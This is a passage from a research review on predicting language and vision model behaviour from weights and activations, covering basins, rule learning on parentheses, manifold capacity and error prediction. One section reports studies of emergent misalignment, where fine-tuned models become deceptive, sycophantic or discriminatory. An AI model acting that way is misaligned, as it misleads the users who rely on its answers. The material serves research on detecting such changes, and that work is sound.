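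As fine-tuning continued, models near the edge of the shortcut cluster sometimes drifted towards the other cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly settled there. Juneja and colleagues suggest that connections measured early in training could predict which rule the finished model will follow. A developer would need to compare several runs, which is affordable for BERT but expensive for a large language model.

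### Does misalignment appear suddenly in fine-tuning?

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to test whether changes in a model's weights signal a dangerous change in behaviour. Many experiments fine-tune with adapters, which add a small correction and leave the original weights unchanged. A rank-1 adapter adds $c\,(a \cdot x)\,b$ to a layer's output, where $x$ is the layer's input and $c$ is a fixed scale. The size of the correction depends on the input's component along $a$, and the correction always lies along $b$, so researchers can follow the whole fine-tuning process by tracking these two vectors.

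Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used such an adapter and reported a sharp transition. During training, the adapter's direction turned abruptly, and they linked this turn to the onset of misaligned behaviour. To find a turn at step $t$, one compares the adapter's displacement five steps earlier with its displacement five steps later:

$$\cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\ v_{t-5} - v_t\big).$$

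The value is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angled turn and 1 if the path doubles back. Random jitter also pushes the value from −1 towards 0, so the measure is unreliable when the vectors are hardly moving.

*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) also measured the model's outputs. Arnold and Lörch described possible order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or verbose an answer is, and had a language model score them. They then calculated how much of the total change in the outputs each one explained. The size of the gradient, which shows how strongly the data push on the weights, peaked before the behaviour changed. Such a peak would give developers the warning they want if it reliably came before a switch and did not also appear when no switch followed.

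Later results cast doubt on that reliability. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the sequence in the opposite order. They reproduced the misalignment, but the gradient showed only an isolated peak near step 200, which they considered spurious. The adapter's direction also turned near step 200 of the first phase, without a matching change in behaviour. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

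Part of this disagreement may arise because Rao and colleagues measured the turn in a rank-1 adapter but compared it with misalignment scores from a run with a rank-32 adapter. Also, a turn that occurs while a new adapter's direction is still forming need not recur when the same adapter is trained further. The study weakens the case for a general warning sign more than it refutes the original observation.

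Its result on realignment is clearer. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back, which looked like a sudden and lasting switch. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again. An experimenter who tracked only the alignment score would have mistaken an effect of answer length for a transition in the model's values.

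### Eight behaviours behind one score

Most studies reduce misalignment to one number, often the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a benchmark in November that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on subjects outside the training data. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

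$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

The shift, averaged over behaviours and datasets, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's shift may be near zero because of how the adapters connected to its unusual architecture, since they changed the attention projections in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral's capability fell by almost 7 percentage points, which could account for some of its large shift.

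The single number predicted the overall amount of misalignment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but predicted its kind poorly. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, compared with 0.07 for repeated measurements of the same model. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the standard questions, but their discrimination shift was 0.18.

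Deception increased in every model, but the formula magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5, while a rise from 5 to 25 per cent counts as 0.21. Before fine-tuning, between 46 and 70 per cent of answers were deceptive by this measure.

Domingues and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, once for each combination, so their results can't establish whether any behaviour changed abruptly. They do show that the standard score is a weak order parameter, because it can stay at zero while one behaviour changes substantially. Averaging over behaviours can also hide jumps, as averaging over prompts can. To look for transitions, researchers would have to track each behaviour separately, with several random seeds.

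### A phase diagram of trained and untrained models

The geometry of activations can also show that training has changed a model, without any test of behaviour. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, published in November, summarise the activations for a document at each layer with two numbers. If $\delta$ is the difference between the document's average activation and the average for other documents, and $C$ is the covariance of the activations within the document, the numbers are

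$$u = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}.$$

The first measures how easily one can tell the document from others. The second is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 along three directions give $d_C = 36/18 = 2$.

Each layer gives a point on a plane with these two coordinates, so a document traces a path as it passes through the network. In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered a small central region and stayed there. In most of 156 runs with random weights, the paths drifted outwards, some towards a state where all tokens of a document look alike and others towards one where documents are hard to tell apart.

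Song and colleagues examined Pythia-1.4B at 19 training checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer points in the central region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. In the same interval, a measure of how far each layer's movement continues the previous layer's fell abruptly to near zero. The rate at which neighbouring paths converge became positive afterwards, without a jump.

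They interpret this as a phase transition, but there was no saved model between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have been gradual over that interval. The share of points inside a boundary can also jump when a compact cloud of points crosses it at a steady speed. Position alone is ambiguous, because the untrained network at step 0 also fell inside the central region. The drop in the second measure is harder to explain by where the boundary lies.

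Ji and colleagues measured a different property in the smaller Pythia-1B, how far the loss departs from a simple parabola as the weights move, and found that it peaked between steps 128 and 512. The similar timing suggests that the early reorganisation affects both weights and activations, though the models differ and neither study tested whether one change leads to the other. Song and colleagues compared their transition to the formation of induction heads but did not measure any ability alongside it. The phase diagram can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, but it is not known whether it could distinguish two equally accurate models that will behave differently on new data.

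## Predicting behaviour on unseen data from measurements on familiar data

Models that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ widely on new data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times, varying only the random details of training. The task, which Juneja and colleagues later used, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies agreed on 93 per cent of the examples on average. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, and so did not follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

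D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. It also affects vision models. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained one model five times to judge whether two shapes are identical. Four runs were almost perfect on new kinds of objects, and the fifth did much worse.

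*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the basins Juneja and colleagues found divide McCoy's models into essentially the same groups as the models' scores on rearranged sentences do. But a developer usually has only one copy of a model, so a measurement on familiar data that predicted how that copy would behave on new data would be more useful.

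### Two rules for parentheses

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a measurement in small transformers that classify strings of parentheses, a task that Wang and Murfet also used. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the first $j$ positions of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts a string if $o(n) = c(n)$. The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position, so that each closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one.

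In the training data, half of the strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them correctly, and half did neither. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each but are nested incorrectly. A model that counts parentheses accepts all of these strings, and a model that checks nesting rejects them all.

The experiment included 270 models with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. Each combination had 15 runs with different random starting weights and data orders. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings.

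Another 79 models, all language models, learned to turn statements into questions. Given "The cat does chase the birds that do sing", a model should move "does" to the front. It could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, and in the training data the two auxiliaries were always the same word. They differ in "The cat that doesn't sleep does eat", where only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question.

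In both populations, the models' answers on new data formed groups that matched the rules. Li and colleagues conclude that a model either follows a rule or does not, with no continuum in between. This describes the one-layer models well, since 61 of those 90 accepted every new string. It describes the 180 models with two or three layers less well. Of these, 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of the new strings, about 22 rejected few or none, and roughly 130 fell between those groups. Only three models rejected every new string. The researchers also plot the groups with t-SNE, a method that places similar models close together and can make groups look more separate than they are.

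Depth and weight decay most influenced which rule a model learned, but chance also mattered. Changing only the random initialization or the data order often moved the rejection rate by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Models that learned nesting often settled on it long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so a developer who stopped training as soon as accuracy on those strings levelled off could end up with a different rule.

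### A rule that shows up only on new strings

Eighteen models followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They rejected about 55 per cent of the new strings, the share that began with a closing parenthesis. Someone who saw only that figure might think these models were guessing.

The same heuristic would score only 75 per cent on familiar data, because every valid string begins with an opening parenthesis but so do about half of the invalid ones. These models scored at least 99 per cent, so something else determined their answers on that data.

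Li and colleagues suspect that the 18 models retain a crude circuit from early training that checks the first symbol. The circuit would help at first, and the model would later learn to override it on familiar strings but not on strings of a new kind. Many other one-layer models seemed to go through a stage of giving the same answers before they learned to count. Weight decay tends to remove circuits a model no longer needs, and all 18 models were among the 30 one-layer models trained without it. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned to count. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not locate the circuit.

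The case matters for prediction because nobody designed the task with this rule in mind. A test built to distinguish counting from nesting would have to classify these models as using one or the other, and either classification would be wrong.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

To predict which rule a model would use, Li and colleagues examined where its attention goes when it reaches the end of a familiar string and gives its answer. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point, as at the third position in "())(". Some attention heads consistently gave violations more attention than all other positions, or consistently less. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it separates violations from other positions in this way on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both.

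No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 deeper models, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, 32 per cent of the models that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head.

The researchers then tested how well different kinds of information could rank models that were not used to fit the predictor. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so random guessing would score 0.5.

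| Information used | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of the attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics, such as the largest weight or the share on the last tenth of the string, predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, even though they make no use of violations. If a developer has already trained and tested many models with the same settings, the settings alone are the best guide, and there is no need to look inside the model. If nobody has tried the combination of depth and weight decay, as is usually the case for a new large model, the settings are almost useless, but the attention patterns keep some of their value. A score of 0.73 still means that about a quarter of the comparisons are wrong.

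The sign was weaker for question formation, where the researchers looked for heads that put more than 20 per cent of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Of those 59, 76 per cent followed the main-clause rule, and these made up 85 per cent of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule. Checking for the head therefore classifies about 57 models correctly, compared with about 53 if one assumes that every model follows the rule.

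### Heads that work against the rule they predict

An attention head that predicts nesting does not necessarily help the model check it. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The effect on new strings depended on which kind of hierarchical head a model had.

Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Models with these heads accepted more of the badly nested strings when the heads lost their usual attention, as expected if the heads were detecting violations. Sign-matching heads, which were far more common, attend to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Models with these heads rejected more of the badly nested strings when the heads lost their usual attention, so that attention had been making the models worse at applying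 the nesting rule.

The reason may lie in how a sign-matching head is defined. Every new string ends with equal numbers of each kind, so the head attends to positions that are not violations rather than to the violations, which are the only evidence that the string is invalid. This does no harm on familiar data, because the invalid strings have unequal numbers and the model can reject them for that. Li and colleagues leave open whether these heads are a side effect of learning to nest or a useful mechanism that malfunctions on new strings.

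The researchers found the opposite effects after sorting heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but a prediction has to sort them by their behaviour on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads classed as sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. When heads were sorted by familiar behaviour, removing their attention patterns usually weakened nesting for both types. In the question-formation models, removing the predictive heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point. The experiments therefore show that a predictive pattern can be useless or harmful to the rule it predicts, but not that it usually is.

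Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Across models, the effects of removal on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24, so the effect on familiar strings explains about 6 per cent of the variation in the effect on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup circuits that can compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. Switching off a component and seeing no change on ordinary test data therefore doesn't show that the component is unimportant.

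### Class manifolds and their capacity

Li and colleagues knew which rules to look for. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) wanted a sign of generalization failure that doesn't require this knowledge. They compared it to cholesterol, which doctors used to predict heart disease before they understood the biology. They measured activations in image classifiers just before the final classification step.

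The activations for all images of one class, such as cats, form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues call the smallest convex shape around this cloud the class's manifold. Unlike the manifolds for weekdays or character counts, this manifold has no ordered values along it and need not be a smooth curve or surface.

They then ask how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. If one projects the activations onto a random subspace, the classes stay separable when the subspace has many dimensions and overlap when it has too few. The critical number $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which they stay separable at least half of the time. For $P$ classes, the manifold capacity is $P/N_{\text{crit}}$, and

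$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

Here $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which a cloud varies, and $R$ is the cloud's radius relative to the distance from its centre to the origin. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses a cloud without making it easier to separate. All three quantities give more weight to the points that matter most for placing a boundary between clouds.

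For an older version of the image classifier MobileNet, $D$ is 13.07 and $\Psi$ is 0.956. For a newer version, they are 10.06 and 0.924. If $R$ is 1 for both, separating two classes takes about 13.7 dimensions in the older version and 10.9 in the newer one. The newer version therefore separates its familiar classes more easily, and it is also slightly more accurate on them, at 75.3 per cent against 74.0. But the older version did better on seven of nine new sets of images.

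Chou and colleagues attribute this pattern to overspecialisation. A network that only has to tell cats from lorries can discard fur patterns that a later task, such as telling breeds apart, might require. Some compression is part of learning, and Chou, Le and colleagues found in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that class manifolds become easier to separate as a network learns. Untrained networks also have high-dimensional clouds and generalise badly, so the measure is informative only for trained networks with similar accuracy.

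### Training many image classifiers

The researchers first looked for predictive measures in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used several network designs and two training algorithms, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random starts for each. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which occur in CIFAR-10. The probe's accuracy was their measure of performance on new data.

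Networks with lower $D$ and lower $\Psi$ on the familiar classes did worse on the new ones, and this held across designs, training algorithms and a second set of new classes. Test accuracy on the familiar classes and simple statistics, such as the share of active units, correlated weakly and inconsistently with performance on the new classes. Accuracy on the familiar classes ranged from 88 to 95 per cent, though, so these networks were less closely matched than McCoy's copies of BERT.

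The participation ratio, a simpler count of effective directions, also predicted behaviour on unseen data well. It has the same formula as $d_C$ in the phase diagram of trained and untrained models. Because several measures of compression predict this behaviour, the results support the general idea of overspecialisation more than they support the particular formula for capacity.

The pattern did not extend to corrupted images. When the researchers added noise or fog to CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the original ten classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one. This makes sense if compression discards information about differences that don't help tell the ten classes apart, since that information isn't needed to classify the corrupted images either.

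### Choosing between two sets of weights

Chou and colleagues then tried the measures on publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The software library PyTorch offers two versions of the weights for 20 network designs, and the newer version has higher ImageNet accuracy. In one network from the RegNet family, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 78.0 to 80.9 per cent but lower a probe's accuracy at identifying types of aircraft from 42.8 to 25.9 per cent.

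The rule predicted that one version would do better on new data if both its $D$ and its $\Psi$ were clearly higher. The researchers checked each prediction on nine sets of images, including flowers, food and skin lesions. They report that 92 of 126 predictions (73 per cent) were right, compared with 37 per cent for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy.

The paper refers to predictions for 15 pairs of weights, but its results list 14, which matches the 126 comparisons at nine per pair. The rule favoured the older weights in 13 pairs and the newer weights in one. The 37 per cent figure for choosing by ImageNet accuracy appears to come from a different set of comparisons, because it matches 67 out of 180, the total for all 20 designs. On the same 126 comparisons, that method would have been right about 40 times, or 32 per cent, which makes the geometric rule look even better.

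The geometric rule looks less impressive when compared with always choosing the older weights, which would have been right 85 times, or 67 per cent. The rule's seven extra successes all come from Wide ResNet-50, the only network for which it favoured the newer weights. The six pairs for which the rule made no prediction do seem sensible ones to leave out, since by the same calculation the newer weights won about half of those comparisons.

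The 14 pairs are also not independent tests. Eight belong to the RegNet family, where the rule was right in 58 of 72 comparisons. For the three vision transformers, it was right in only 12 of 27. If newer training methods tend to compress representations and also harm performance on new classes, many pairs would repeat one underlying comparison. A better test would use pairs trained with the same method, where nobody knows in advance which version is likely to perform better.

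Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a geometric prediction must commit to a specific quantity, which should distinguish between possible explanations. Chou and colleagues committed to two quantities, $D$ and $\Psi$, after their CIFAR-10 experiments. But on the pretrained networks, other measures and pairs of measures achieved between 62 and 76 per cent, some slightly more than $D$ and $\Psi$ together, so the test does little to distinguish between explanations.

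The outcome also differs from a switch in behaviour. Accuracy on new classes varies by degrees, and a newly trained probe classifies them instead of the original network. When the researchers retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, rather than training only a probe, the older and newer weights performed about equally well.

### Spotting the errors of one language model

Li and Chou compare whole models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predict which questions a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, will get wrong. They start with tasks where researchers already know at least part of the model's method.

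One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model can answer by working out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. To find where the model stores such an intermediate result, the researchers search for a subspace of its activations that controls the answer. If the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, they replace the activation $r_{\text{base}}$ from one prompt with

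$$(I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}},$$

which keeps everything from the first prompt except the part inside the subspace, and takes that part from a second prompt. A computer adjusts $Q$ until the model's answers change in the way the proposed method says they should.

Huang and colleagues predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly by copying the question's activations in the subspace into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the copied value implies, it probably computed that value in the usual way, and they predict a correct answer to the new question. Otherwise, they predict an error.

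They compared this method, counterfactual simulation, with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They tested all three on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 0.5. In the second task in the table, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

| Questions | Model's confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
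|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar format | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best predictor for familiar price questions but one of the worst after the currency symbol changed. It had presumably learned something that correlated with correct answers only in the familiar format. Counterfactual simulation gave the best result in eight of the ten altered settings tested.

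The method's advantage was small where Huang and colleagues knew less about the mechanism. On general-knowledge questions with a distracting passage added, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence. The only structure they could use there was the multiple-choice format. In another variant, relabelling the options A to D as Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta lowered the model's accuracy from 65 to 60 per cent. A model can get a question about algebra or law wrong for many reasons unrelated to the format.

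Huang and colleagues' method also gives less advance notice than the others. Li and Chou need only familiar data, so they can make predictions before anyone has seen a new input. Huang and colleagues need the new prompt, the model's activations on it, and several more runs of the model for each prompt. A developer could use their method to flag a doubtful answer, but not to predict which prompts will cause trouble. *Inside-Out*, which uses circuits in vision transformers to choose between models, also needs unlabelled images from the new setting.

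### Whether a predictor has to be a cause

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answer can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that a predictor needn't be a cause. The same group had already taken this position in a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024). The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups predict different things.

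Li and colleagues compare many models and ask which rule each one learned. A by-product of learning the rule is enough for this. They cite the genetic link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change their tolerance, but their natural hair colour still helps predict it. Such a sign is reliable only while the link holds, and a new architecture or training method could break the link without warning.

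Huang and colleagues compare many inputs given to one model. The by-products of a learned rule may be present whether or not the model applies the rule correctly to a question, so they can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A feature the model uses to compute its answer is more useful because an error in the feature leads to an error in the answer.

Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations predicted errors poorly even though they strongly controlled the answer. They suggest that the model computes these representations correctly whether its final answer is right or wrong. A measurement useful for predicting errors therefore has to come from the step that fails. In the price task, for example, a model might always represent the lower limit accurately and go wrong only when it compares the price with that limit.

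Knowing the cause can also suggest what to test, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues disrupted Claude's line breaking with "@@". A correlation across 270 models would have given them no reason to try that string.

Researchers could compare the two approaches directly on the parentheses models by looking for causal features in each model and testing whether those features predict its answers to individual new strings. The 18 first-symbol models would be the hardest cases, because their answers to familiar strings give no sign of the heuristic. Researchers who used only those strings to search for causal features might find the mechanism that the models stop using when the strings change.
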